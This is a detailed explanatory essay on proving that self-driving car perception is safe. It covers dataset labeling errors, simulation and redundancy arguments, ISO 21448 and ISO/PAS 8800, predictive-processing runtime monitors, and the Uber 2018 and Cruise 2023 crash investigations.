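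That figure overstates how bad KITTI's labels are for driving. It includes regions deliberately excluded from KITTI's scoring, and many of the missing objects are tiny or partly hidden. The table shows the errors, as a share of the original labels, that remain when Penquitt and colleagues count only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose type was clear.

| Dataset | Missing objects | Misplaced boxes | Wrong type |
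|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

A labeling error rate of 2% or 3% matters little for deciding which of two detectors is better, but it matters a great deal in a safety case, because labelers and detectors tend to have trouble with the same objects. Suppose perception misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and the labelers overlook 240, including 50 of the 100 that perception missed. The test then shows 50 misses among 9,760 labeled pedestrians, so the measured miss rate is about half the true one.

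Bad labels can also distort training. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Penquitt and colleagues say that the ranking of detectors stayed largely stable across the datasets, except on KITTI, where the general-purpose detector Grounding DINO rose from fourth place to first. They suggest that the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to its labels. A network can learn to leave out what the labelers left out, which raises its score when the test labels have the same omissions.

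Software can find some of these errors. Several of the same researchers reported in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that their semi-automatic search missed up to 66% of label errors. Such searches mostly look for places where a detector disagrees with the labels, so they are least likely to find an object that both missed. Labeling data with AI saves money but has a similar weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby say that training data labeled this way can't be considered high quality.

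Labelers can disagree without either being mistaken, because a definition may not settle every case. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) defines a pedestrian as a person within the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. A labeler still has to decide whether a man half seated on a stationary bicycle is a pedestrian. Czarnecki and Salay recommend measuring how often labelers disagree, because frequent disagreement may mean that the definition needs work.

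### What a recording can establish

If the labels are good, a test on recorded sensor data measures the error rate of one version of the perception software, with one set of sensors, in the kinds of scenes recorded. Engineers can repeat the test after every software change, but they need new recordings if they move a camera or replace the lidar. The result also doesn't cover a car whose camera has slipped out of alignment since the car left the factory.

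Perception is harder to test on rare objects. If a type of object, such as an overturned trailer, appears once in 10,000 hours of driving, a 100,000-hour collection will contain about ten examples. Even if perception detects all ten, its true miss rate for such objects could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The developer can stage more examples on a proving ground, but only of objects that somebody has thought of.

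Changing the planner can also undermine the result, because the recordings come mostly from human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that recordings made under the car's own planner would seem more suitable, but these would require new drives and make development impractical. As described earlier, the developer can recalculate the error rate for a planner that leads the car into some types of scene more often, but not for one that leads to views missing from the recordings.

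The most dangerous of these views may be the ones that follow a perception error. Suppose a human driver notices a stopped van early and slows from 20 m/s to 10 m/s by the time it is 40 meters away. Low sun then hides the van from the camera for 1.5 seconds. When the perception system is tested on this recording, it detects the van with 25 meters left, and a car moving at 10 m/s needs only about 6 meters to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the self-driving car had been in control and had not detected the van earlier either, it would still have been moving at 20 m/s when the sun hid the van. After the same 1.5 seconds, it would have 10 meters left and need 25 to stop. The same perception error leads to a crash in this case but not in the recording, because the car's speed now depends on what it perceived instead of what the human driver saw.

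A developer can look for such effects by driving the new planner under supervision and comparing its speeds, distances and viewing angles with those in the recordings. This takes far less driving than measuring a crash rate, since every trip provides data.

### Rebuilding a simulated world

Jha and colleagues propose a simulation test for systemic faults, which affect a whole class of inputs and persist. Their main example is a perception system that is blind to red cars. Others are placing every object 10 feet too far left, drawing every box 10% too large or small, and misreading stop signs. The test works as follows:

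1. Generate a simulated world, with every object's position, speed and type known.
2. Render it as the data that the car's sensors would produce.
3. Let perception build a world model from this data.
4. Compare that model with the simulated world.

In simulation, the ground truth is known exactly, so nobody has to label the data. Engineers can also change one thing at a time. If perception detects a blue hatchback but misses the same hatchback in red, they know the change in color caused the miss.

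Jha and colleagues think that a few million simulated miles, with some rain and fog added, could give reasonable assurance that no systemic faults remain. That is far fewer than the billions of miles needed to measure a death rate, because the test isn't meant to find extremely rare events. The estimate is plausible for faults that can appear in the simulator. If one vehicle in 10,000 triggers a fault and the simulated car passes five vehicles a mile, 2 million miles will include about 1,000 vehicles that trigger it.

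But the simulator must contain that kind of vehicle. If none of its 500 vehicle designs triggers the fault, more simulated driving won't reveal it. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) lists the limited number of objects and the limited variety of surroundings as problems that remain even when a neural network makes simulated images look more like real ones.

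The rendering also has to be realistic enough that any dangerous error perception makes in a real scene recurs in the simulated copy. Looking real to a person doesn't guarantee this. Jha and colleagues themselves argue that changing a few pixels can change a network's answer, and every rendering differs from a photograph by far more than that. However, systemic faults are easier to reproduce than isolated ones, because they affect many similar scenes and so can't depend on the exact pixels of one.

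To check the simulator, a developer can recreate recorded scenes in it, run the same perception software on the recorded and simulated versions, and compare the errors scene by scene. Comparing only average error rates could be misleading, because perception might miss 3% of the cars in both versions but miss different cars. The developer should repeat the check after retraining the perception network, because the new network may rely on image details that the old one ignored. Hoss and colleagues consider real recordings essential in any case, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

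### How redundancy shortens the test

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target for perception of less than one dangerous error in a billion hours. Showing directly that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion hours of error-free recordings at 95% confidence. Redundancy could make the test much shorter. Mobileye divides perception into a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel, and says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of each channel's probability of missing it.

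Suppose each channel has a dangerous miss about once in 32,000 hours, a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels have one in the same hour is

> (3.2 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁹

To show that one channel meets its own target, a developer needs about 3 / (3.2 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 95,000 hours without a dangerous miss. A fleet of 100 cars could record that in 40 days of nonstop driving, and the developer can test both channels on the same recordings.

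Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities works only for misses. If each channel has a dangerous phantom as often as a dangerous miss, a car that brakes whenever either channel reports a danger will brake for a phantom about once in 16,000 hours. The RSS paper therefore has three systems vote. Any of the three pairs could miss a danger together or invent one together, and these six cases give the 6 in the paper's bound of 6cp². If failures are independent, the bound limits each system to one failure in 77,000 hours, and showing that each system meets this limit takes about 230,000 hours. The paper's figure of 10⁵ is therefore right only as an order of magnitude.

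The derivation also leaves out the unit of time. It defines p as the probability that a system misjudges the current situation, and concludes that about 10⁵ "examples" are enough, but the paper's introduction gives the figure in hours. The unit matters because the argument squares the probability. The table keeps the same two channels, each failing once in 32,000 hours, and varies only the window in which two failures count as simultaneous.

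| Window | Chance that one channel fails in it | Chance that both do | Joint failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 minute | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 seconds | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The right window depends on how long failures last. If a typical miss lasts a few seconds, two independent misses in the same hour will hardly ever overlap, so a one-hour window is conservative. But if each failure lasts ten hours, perhaps because a sensor has been knocked out of position, the failures will overlap about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is 20 times the target.

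### Failures that both channels share

The independence of the two channels matters far more than the length of the window. If 1% of the camera channel's dangerous misses have a cause that also makes the other channel miss the same object, these joint misses occur 0.01 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, about 300 times the target. A shorter window doesn't reduce this rate, because both channels fail at the same moment.

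| Share of one channel's misses with a common cause | Joint misses per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ | On target |
| 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 33 times |
| 1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | About 300 times |
| 10% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | About 3,000 times |

Even if only one miss in 32,000 had a common cause, the joint rate would be double the target. As with the factor c, the recordings that support the rest of the argument can't rule this out. If 1% of the misses had a common cause, there would still be a 97% chance of recording no joint miss in 95,000 hours.

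Gottschalk and colleagues express the problem with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two channels that each fail with a small probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

> ρp + p²

Redundancy therefore provides its full benefit only if ρ is about as small as p. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that ρ is this small takes essentially as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the 3 billion hours are still needed.

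They also estimate that, on their most favorable assumptions, a direct test of perception needs 1.5 trillion labeled frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. At their lowest labeling cost, about 0.78 euros a frame, that correlation raises the total from 40 million euros to 29 billion. Automatic labeling would be cheaper, but the developer would then have to show that its errors were rare enough.

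Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say there is no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, and they see no strong reason to believe it. In 2020, Rushby and his coauthors had called independence plausible, especially for sensors that use different physical effects. In the later paper, Bloomfield and Rushby object that some scenes are hard for every system, which is also why they warn against multiplying failure rates. They add that such scenes don't become rarer as developers work through them.

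Hard scenes can cause joint failures even if the sensors share no weakness. Suppose that in 1% of scenes a pedestrian is mostly hidden behind a parked car, and each of two channels misses her 30% of the time. In all other scenes, each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Within each group of scenes, the two channels' misses are independent. Overall, each channel misses about 0.4% of pedestrians, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will miss about 1.6 in 100,000. The true figure is 90 in 100,000, more than 50 times as many, and almost all of these joint misses involve the hidden pedestrians.

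Measurements on real sensors support this explanation. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that every camera and lidar detector it tested did better when more of the object was visible. Distance affected the camera detectors more, while a pedestrian's speed and other attributes affected the lidar detectors more.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera and lidar detections of 187,544 objects in nuScenes. The lidar missed but the camera detected 16.8% of the traffic cones, 14.2% of the bicycles and 13.7% of the pedestrians, compared with 5.3% of the cars and 2.9% of the trucks. These cases were most common between 10 and 30 meters, close enough to matter for braking in a city. Both sensors did worse beyond 50 meters. The camera therefore makes up for many of the lidar's misses, but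 if the camera fails, the lidar won't detect those objects. A majority vote among camera, lidar and radar systems would reject a cone that only the camera detected.

These results don't give the correlation between dangerous misses. Measuring that would require counting the objects that both sensors missed for long enough to cause a crash. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between errors, but on small image-recognition tasks. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate data reduced it to 0.58, while giving them different architectures made almost no difference. When five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a stand-in for different sensors, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results don't transfer directly to camera, lidar and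 radar, which differ much more than five viewing angles do.

A correlation of 0.25 would make the joint failure rate only four times lower than a single channel's, and a correlation of 0.01 would make it 100 times lower. Either improvement is worth having in a car, but the safety case in the two-channel example requires a joint failure rate about 32,000 times lower.

Developers can also compare sensors with each other, which would avoid labeling. Hoss and colleagues describe a proposal to treat the majority result as the truth and count any sensor with a different result as wrong. A large fleet could do this over billions of kilometers. However, if the camera and lidar both missed a pedestrian whom the radar detected, the method would count the radar's detection as false. It can find failures of individual sensors but not shared failures, which matter most to the redundancy argument.

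### What the two ISO standards require

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A neural network that misses a pedestrian may have no malfunction in this sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality," meaning hazards that remain when everything works as designed. The developer has to identify triggering conditions, such as low sun or a poor reflection, that could expose a weakness in perception and lead to dangerous behavior. Tests then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, both in known scenarios and in ones nobody has yet identified. A preliminary 2019 version covered only driver-assistance systems, while the 2022 standard extends to fully automated driving. According to Hoss and colleagues, the 2019 version did not specify how to carry out perception tests.

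ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification," is a document that ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains that the two other standards didn't sufficiently address the risks particular to AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a process in which the developer starts with an assurance argument and a set of safety requirements before managing the data and developing the model. The requirements draw on a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses discovered once the system is in use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that work on the argument continues throughout the system's life.

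Data is central to the specification. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm use the specification to design a process for collecting, labeling, selecting and maintaining datasets, including a safety analysis of what could go wrong. A developer following this process would treat the missing labels in a dataset like KITTI as a possible cause of crashes and set a limit on them before training begins.

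But ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify the permitted error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes the specification for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves on some roads but need a human to take over on request. The ISCaP template by Salay and colleagues, described earlier, offers one way to derive these rates.

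## Checking the model while the car is driving

Tests before release estimate how often perception will go wrong, but they can't detect an error in the world model while the car is driving. The car may also meet something that was in none of the recordings or simulations. Jha and colleagues therefore want the car to keep checking its model as it drives, by predicting each sensor's next reading and comparing the prediction with the actual reading. They call this method predictive processing, a term from psychology.

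### Predicting what the sensors will report

Conventional perception infers the world model from each new sensor frame. Jha and colleagues call this "anti-causal" because it reasons from an image back to its cause. This is difficult because many different scenes can produce the same image. It also lets a single frame, which may be wrong, override a model built from hundreds of earlier frames.

Predictive processing reverses the direction:

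1. The software moves every object in the model forward to the time of the next sensor reading.
2. It works out what each sensor should then report.
3. It subtracts the prediction from the actual report to get the prediction error.
4. If the error is small, it adjusts the model slightly. A large error is a surprise, which a slower level of software investigates.

Predictions also make sensor data easier to interpret. Software that searches each frame from scratch for lane markings may lose them where the paint has worn away. If the model predicts where the markings should be, the software can search there first, or extend the lines from earlier frames.

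When the model is uncertain, the car can keep two versions of it and compare how well they predict. Suppose an object at the roadside might be a cyclist or a pedestrian. Cyclists usually travel along the road and pedestrians usually cross it, so the two versions soon predict different positions, and the wrong one has larger prediction errors over time.

The designers must choose what to predict. Predicting every pixel would produce errors about details that don't matter, such as the exact color of a car. Jha and colleagues prefer to predict the list of detected objects. This makes the comparison simple but causes a problem with objects the detector never reports.

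This approach differs from conventional perception partly in degree, since most systems already track objects from frame to frame. Rushby said in 2022 that the novelty is giving the model more weight than usual. Some trackers give it very little. The software in the 2018 Uber crash, for example, stopped using an object's past movement whenever it changed the object's classification.

Many psychologists think that human perception also works by prediction, and that slower, deliberate thought takes over when something unexpected happens. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) starts from the same theory of fast and slow thinking. Jha and colleagues find the resemblance to human perception encouraging but justify their design on engineering grounds.

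### One update in numbers

Jha and colleagues compare their method to a Kalman filter, a standard way of combining a prediction with a measurement. Suppose the model predicts that the car ahead will be 30 meters away, with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and the sensor's own standard deviation is 2 meters. The filter gives the new reading a weight of

> K = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

If the sensor reports 32 meters, the prediction error is 2 meters, and the filter moves the estimate by a fifth of that, to 30.4 meters. The new estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.9 meters, so it is slightly more precise than the prediction.

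Now suppose the sensor reports 45 meters. The expected spread of the prediction error combines both uncertainties:

> √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 meters

An error of 15 meters is 6.7 times this spread. If errors follow a normal distribution, one this large should occur about once in 50 billion readings, so the cause is almost certainly something other than ordinary measurement error. The sensor may have failed, or the car ahead may have changed lanes and revealed another car beyond it. A filter that didn't check for such large errors would move the estimate to 33 meters, and a system that used only the latest frame would move it to 45 meters and might speed up.

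The developer has to decide how large an error counts as a surprise. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations and ten readings a second, ordinary noise would cause a false alarm about every 37 seconds for this one distance. A threshold of 5 would reduce that to about one every two days, but errors of up to 11 meters would not raise an alarm. Real sensors produce large errors more often than they would if their errors were normally distributed, so the false-alarm rates would be higher.

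A small prediction error shows only that the model and the sensor agree. Suppose a fault makes the sensor's reading of the distance to the car ahead drift upward by 10 centimeters per frame. If the filter keeps giving each reading a weight of 0.2, the prediction error settles at half a meter, far too small to count as a surprise. After ten seconds, the model overestimates the distance by almost 10 meters. A second sensor without the fault would expose the drift.

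### Responding to a surprise

Jha and colleagues say there are only three ways to respond to a surprise: adjust the sensors, adjust the model, or adjust the world, usually by moving the car. The table gives their examples.

| Surprise | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor disagrees with the model for a few frames | A brief error in sensing or interpretation | Ignore that sensor for a while and rely on the others |
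| The cameras fail when the car faces the sun | Glare | Change lanes to get into the shade of a truck |
| The cameras lose the lane markings | Fog | Infer the lanes from the movements of nearby cars, using radar |
| Many sensors disagree with the model | The world changed in a way the model didn't predict | Correct the model, or rebuild it from new sensor data |

Each response has drawbacks. A truck that shades the cameras may also block their view. While the model is being rebuilt, the car must rely for several frames on the conventional perception that the design was meant to avoid.

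Choosing a response may take knowledge that no sensor provides. Suppose the car is on a freeway, following a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. The detector correctly reports a van from far away, but reports a bicycle when the car gets closer. This is a surprise because the model predicted a van. The slower level of software applies the rule that bicycles aren't allowed on this freeway and concludes that the object is still a van.

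That conclusion is correct in this case, but the rule is weak evidence for it, because bicycles fall off racks and people sometimes ride where they shouldn't. The object's speed is better evidence, because nobody rides a bicycle at 65 miles per hour. If the object slowed to 15 miles per hour, it could be a real cyclist, and the software should not use the traffic rule to dismiss that possibility.

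*Connected Dependability Cage* describes a similar test with a real Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. The researchers attached a poster of a car to a box and placed it in the Volkswagen's path. The camera system reported a truck, while the lidar system detected points but didn't classify them as a vehicle. Once the box was inside the zone the car needed to keep clear, a monitor detected that the two systems disagreed and stopped the car. Stopping was sensible in the parking lot, but stopping on the freeway behind the painted van could cause a rear-end collision. The slower level of reasoning is meant to avoid such stops.

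In cars that need a human to take over on request, the driver could do the reasoning instead. Rushby (2021), in *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, suggests using a surprise to trigger the handover. The software would then not have to make the hardest decisions, but a driver who has been reading needs time to understand the road and may have very little after a surprise.

### The argument by cases

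Jha and colleagues use prediction errors to organize the safety argument for the model. They want to show that it is always safely approximate, meaning that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in the world. They divide the argument as follows:

- **The prediction error is small.** The model is then safely approximate, provided that perception has no systemic faults. Testing in simulation before release has to rule these out.
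- **The error is large because hardware has failed.** The car's computing platform handles this with ordinary fault tolerance.
- **The error is large because of a brief, local mistake in perception.** The software keeps or extrapolates the old values for a few frames, since the world rarely changes much in that time, or uses other sensors.
- **The error persists or affects several sensors.** This is a true surprise, and the slower level repairs the model or moves the car.

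They think this structure could make the argument deductive, meaning its conclusion must be true if every case holds. But the car must also recognize which case it is in, and at first a brief mistake can look like a true surprise. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars and only one camera sees her clearly. Only that camera then disagrees with the model, which is the sign of a brief mistake. If the software keeps the old values for three frames at ten frames a second, a car at 30 miles per hour travels another 4 meters before it starts to respond.

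The car could slow down gently while it waits for more evidence. That would reduce the danger without risking an emergency stop over a false report. But the safety case would need a limit on how long the software may wait, and the car would have to keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead to allow for that delay.

The case of small errors also has a gap, because it excludes systemic faults but the detector might still fail on a single oddly shaped trailer. If the detector misses the trailer from the first frame onward, the model never contains it and the prediction error stays small. Testing can't rule out every such object. Jha and colleagues say that a critical next step is to assess whether surprises always occur when they should, for instance by corrupting perception's output in simulation.

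### A car blind to red vehicles

The earlier example of perception that can't detect red cars is the clearest test of the argument. Suppose a red car is standing in the lane ahead. The model contains no red car, so it predicts that the detector will report none. The detector does report none, so the prediction error stays at zero until the crash.

Rushby replied in May 2022 that other traffic may reveal the red car. If a blue car passes behind it, the blue car disappears from view when the model predicts that it should be visible, which is a surprise. In slides from July 2022, Jha and colleagues describe how the software then infers that something must be hiding the blue car, adds a likely obstacle to the model and directs perception to look for it.

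This works only if the self-driving car was already tracking something that then passes behind the red car. Nothing vanishes on an empty road, and if the blue car was hidden from the start, the model never contained it, so its absence isn't surprising.

The clue may also come too late. If the blue car vanishes for a few frames, the software treats this as a brief detection failure and keeps the blue car in the model. Suppose the software waits a second before inferring an obstacle. If the self-driving car is traveling at 20 m/s and was 60 meters from the red car when the blue car vanished, it now has 40 meters left and can stop in 25 by braking at 8 m/s². If it was only 40 meters away, it has 20 meters left, which is too short a distance to stop in.

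Rushby also proposed two perception systems that use the same sensors but have different network designs and training data. Both could contribute to one model, or one could supply the main model while the other checks that planned actions are safe. The car could swap their roles from time to time. If only one system fails to detect red cars, the other's output causes a surprise. Another option is a specialized system that looks only for imminent collisions.

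How much this helps depends on how often both systems miss the same vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby say that diverse components generally make a system more reliable, but that it is hard to show by how much in a particular case. In the handwriting experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, different designs and training data made only a modest difference.

Using one sensor to test another seems more promising to me. *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, a 2022 paper from Jha's group, suggests building a model from camera data and calculating what a proximity sensor should then detect. Roy, Cobb and colleagues describe this as a test that the model can fail. In the example, the camera-based model predicts an open lane, but lidar pulses return from 60 meters ahead, whatever the other traffic is doing. For this to work, the software has to compare distances,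 not just lists of objects, because the lidar's object detector might also fail to recognize the car. That is a reason to use predictions closer to the raw data than Jha and colleagues preferred.

### What later experiments tested

Jha and colleagues said in 2020 that they were working on a case study. Roy and colleagues later built a two-layer monitor based on the same ideas and tested each layer separately on still images.

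The lower layer checks whether an image resembles the network's training images. For each type of object, it records the usual pattern of activity inside the network and which features usually influence the decision. A new image counts as a surprise if it is far from either pattern. In five tests, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the monitor rejected 84% to 98% of unfamiliar ones.

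These tests were fairly easy, since some only required distinguishing small photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers. The false alarms would also be a problem on the road. If a monitor wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images and the camera takes ten a second, the monitor will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

The upper layer looks for objects that don't belong in a scene, such as an elephant in a living room. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes this layer more fully. One network predicts an object's type from its appearance alone, and another also considers the types, sizes and positions of the objects around it. A large difference between the two predictions counts as a surprise.

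Acharya and colleagues tested this on about 106,000 photographs into which they had pasted misplaced objects. They report a score of 0.98, where 1 means that the monitor always ranks a misplaced object as more surprising than an ordinary one and 0.5 is chance. A simpler monitor that treats low confidence in the object's type as the warning sign scored only 0.043. Reversing that rule, so that high confidence is the warning sign, would therefore score about 0.96. This suggests that the pasted objects may have been easy to spot for reasons unrelated to context, for example because nothing in the scene covered them.

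Roy and colleagues report that the second network named 98% of ordinary objects correctly but only 30% of misplaced ones. A car can therefore use context to detect that an object is odd, such as the bicycle on the freeway, but it shouldn't rely on context to identify the object.

None of these tests used the central idea of the 2020 design, which is to predict the next frame from earlier ones. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) come closer in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, using simulated driving. Their system learns a world model made of unlabeled numbers. At each step, it compares the state it predicted with the state it infers from the sensors. If the difference is abnormally large, it looks for the group of sensors that gives the smallest difference and ignores the rest. They prepared the system for this by randomly removing sensors during training.

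They then corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, delays and other faults, without telling the system which ones. The system generally kept driving well as sensors failed, while systems without this method got worse. On one type of noise, it did about as well as a system trained on that noise.

At least one sensor always worked in the experiments, so they don't cover a fault that affects every sensor. The method also treats surprise as a sign of a bad sensor. When the child runs into the road, the camera that detects her produces the most surprising data, and ignoring that camera would remove the surprise. The experiments corrupted sensors instead of staging sudden events, so they don't show how often the method would discard a correct warning.

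In October 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby still recommended predictive processing, but they called assured perception a longer-term challenge. For the near term, they recommended the layered monitors described earlier.

### How well monitors detect missed objects

Other researchers have built programs that monitor an existing detector for signs of failure. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) use software to turn a written rule into a small program that checks the detector's output. Under the rule, once the detector has classified something within 30 meters as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

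In 100 difficult simulated scenarios, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one of those failures, low sun made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished at close range. The monitor raised no false alarms in another 100 simulations of ordinary scenarios.

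The samples are small, so with 95% confidence the monitor could miss as many as 21% of such failures and raise a false alarm in up to 3.6% of ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang don't report the false alarm rate for difficult scenarios in which the detector worked, where false alarms seem more likely.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has the true identity of every object, but a car on the road can't. The original rule has the red-car problem too, because it applies only after the detector has recognized a pedestrian.

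A monitor that uses the detector's internal activity might detect objects that never appear in its output. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) summarizes the activity in a lidar detector's early layers and passes the summaries from the last four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to a small network. The network estimates whether the detector is currently missing a road user in a strip 50 meters long and 11 meters wide in front of the car. In 918 of the 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, or about 15%, the detector missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in that strip.

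The table shows the effect of making the monitor more sensitive. The last column is calculated from the published rates and the number of frames of each kind.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Good frames that it wrongly flags | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Alarms raised at random would be correct 15% of the time, so the most sensitive setting is only slightly better than guessing. The alarm would be on in nearly four out of five frames, and a car that braked at every alarm could hardly drive. Using four frames instead of one helps, since a similar monitor that used only the current frame wrongly flagged 82% of good frames at the same sensitivity. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining the monitor with other evidence.

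Weak alarms are more useful where a false one does little harm. Rushby suggested in 2021 that surprises could trigger the car's event recorder, so that engineers can later study what went wrong. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, a monitor on a Volkswagen flagged the unfamiliar posture of a person lying on the ground, and the car stopped and saved the sensor data. After the researchers retrained the network on that data, it recognized the person and the monitor raised no alarm. But they tested this on the same kind of scene in the same parking lot, so the result doesn't show that the network would recognize someone lying on a dark road in the rain.

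## What crashes and fleet records show about the split

After a self-driving car crashes, investigators can often recover what its world model contained and what the planner did with it. They can then ask whether the crash was caused by an error in the model, an action that was unsafe given the model, or something outside both claims of the safety case. The best-documented crashes had more than one of these causes.

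### Uber, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles per hour when a woman walked across the road ahead, pushing a bicycle. The car hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the software recorded about her.

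| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
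| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it usually treated her as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The car was still 74 meters away 3.9 seconds before impact, and braking from that point at a moderate 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

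Jha and colleagues present the crash as a failure of the model, and they are right about these first few seconds. They are right even if the developer leaves prediction to the planner, because a road user's current speed belongs in the model and the software kept losing track of her speed.

In the last 1.2 seconds, the model did show an obstacle in the car's lane, but the planner still didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, to avoid violent stops for false alarms. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

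That was an unsafe action given the model, but removing the delay would not have prevented the collision. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from her when the one-second delay began. Its brakes could have stopped it in about 21 meters if they had taken hold instantly, but Uber's software limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. Without the limit on how quickly braking built up, the impact speed would have been about 17 miles per hour.

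The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, a crude, separate monitor like those described earlier. It was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

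The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the Uber crash, and neither claim in the safety case covers that failure. Uber relied on her to brake in emergencies, but she was looking at her phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A safety case for a supervised test car therefore also needs a claim about the operator, with its own evidence.

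### Cruise, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove forward, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by outside lawyers with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The Cruise car's model was accurate until the human driver hit the pedestrian. It had correctly classified and tracked the driver's car and the pedestrian, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, and did not account for a collision between them. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds after the other car did.

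Exponent calculates that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her, but it started 0.25 seconds before. Exponent also states that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 seconds because that collision happened more than two seconds before the deadline. The many passages redacted from the published copy may explain this. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Under RSS, the car would probably not be responsible, so the first impact fits neither claim well.

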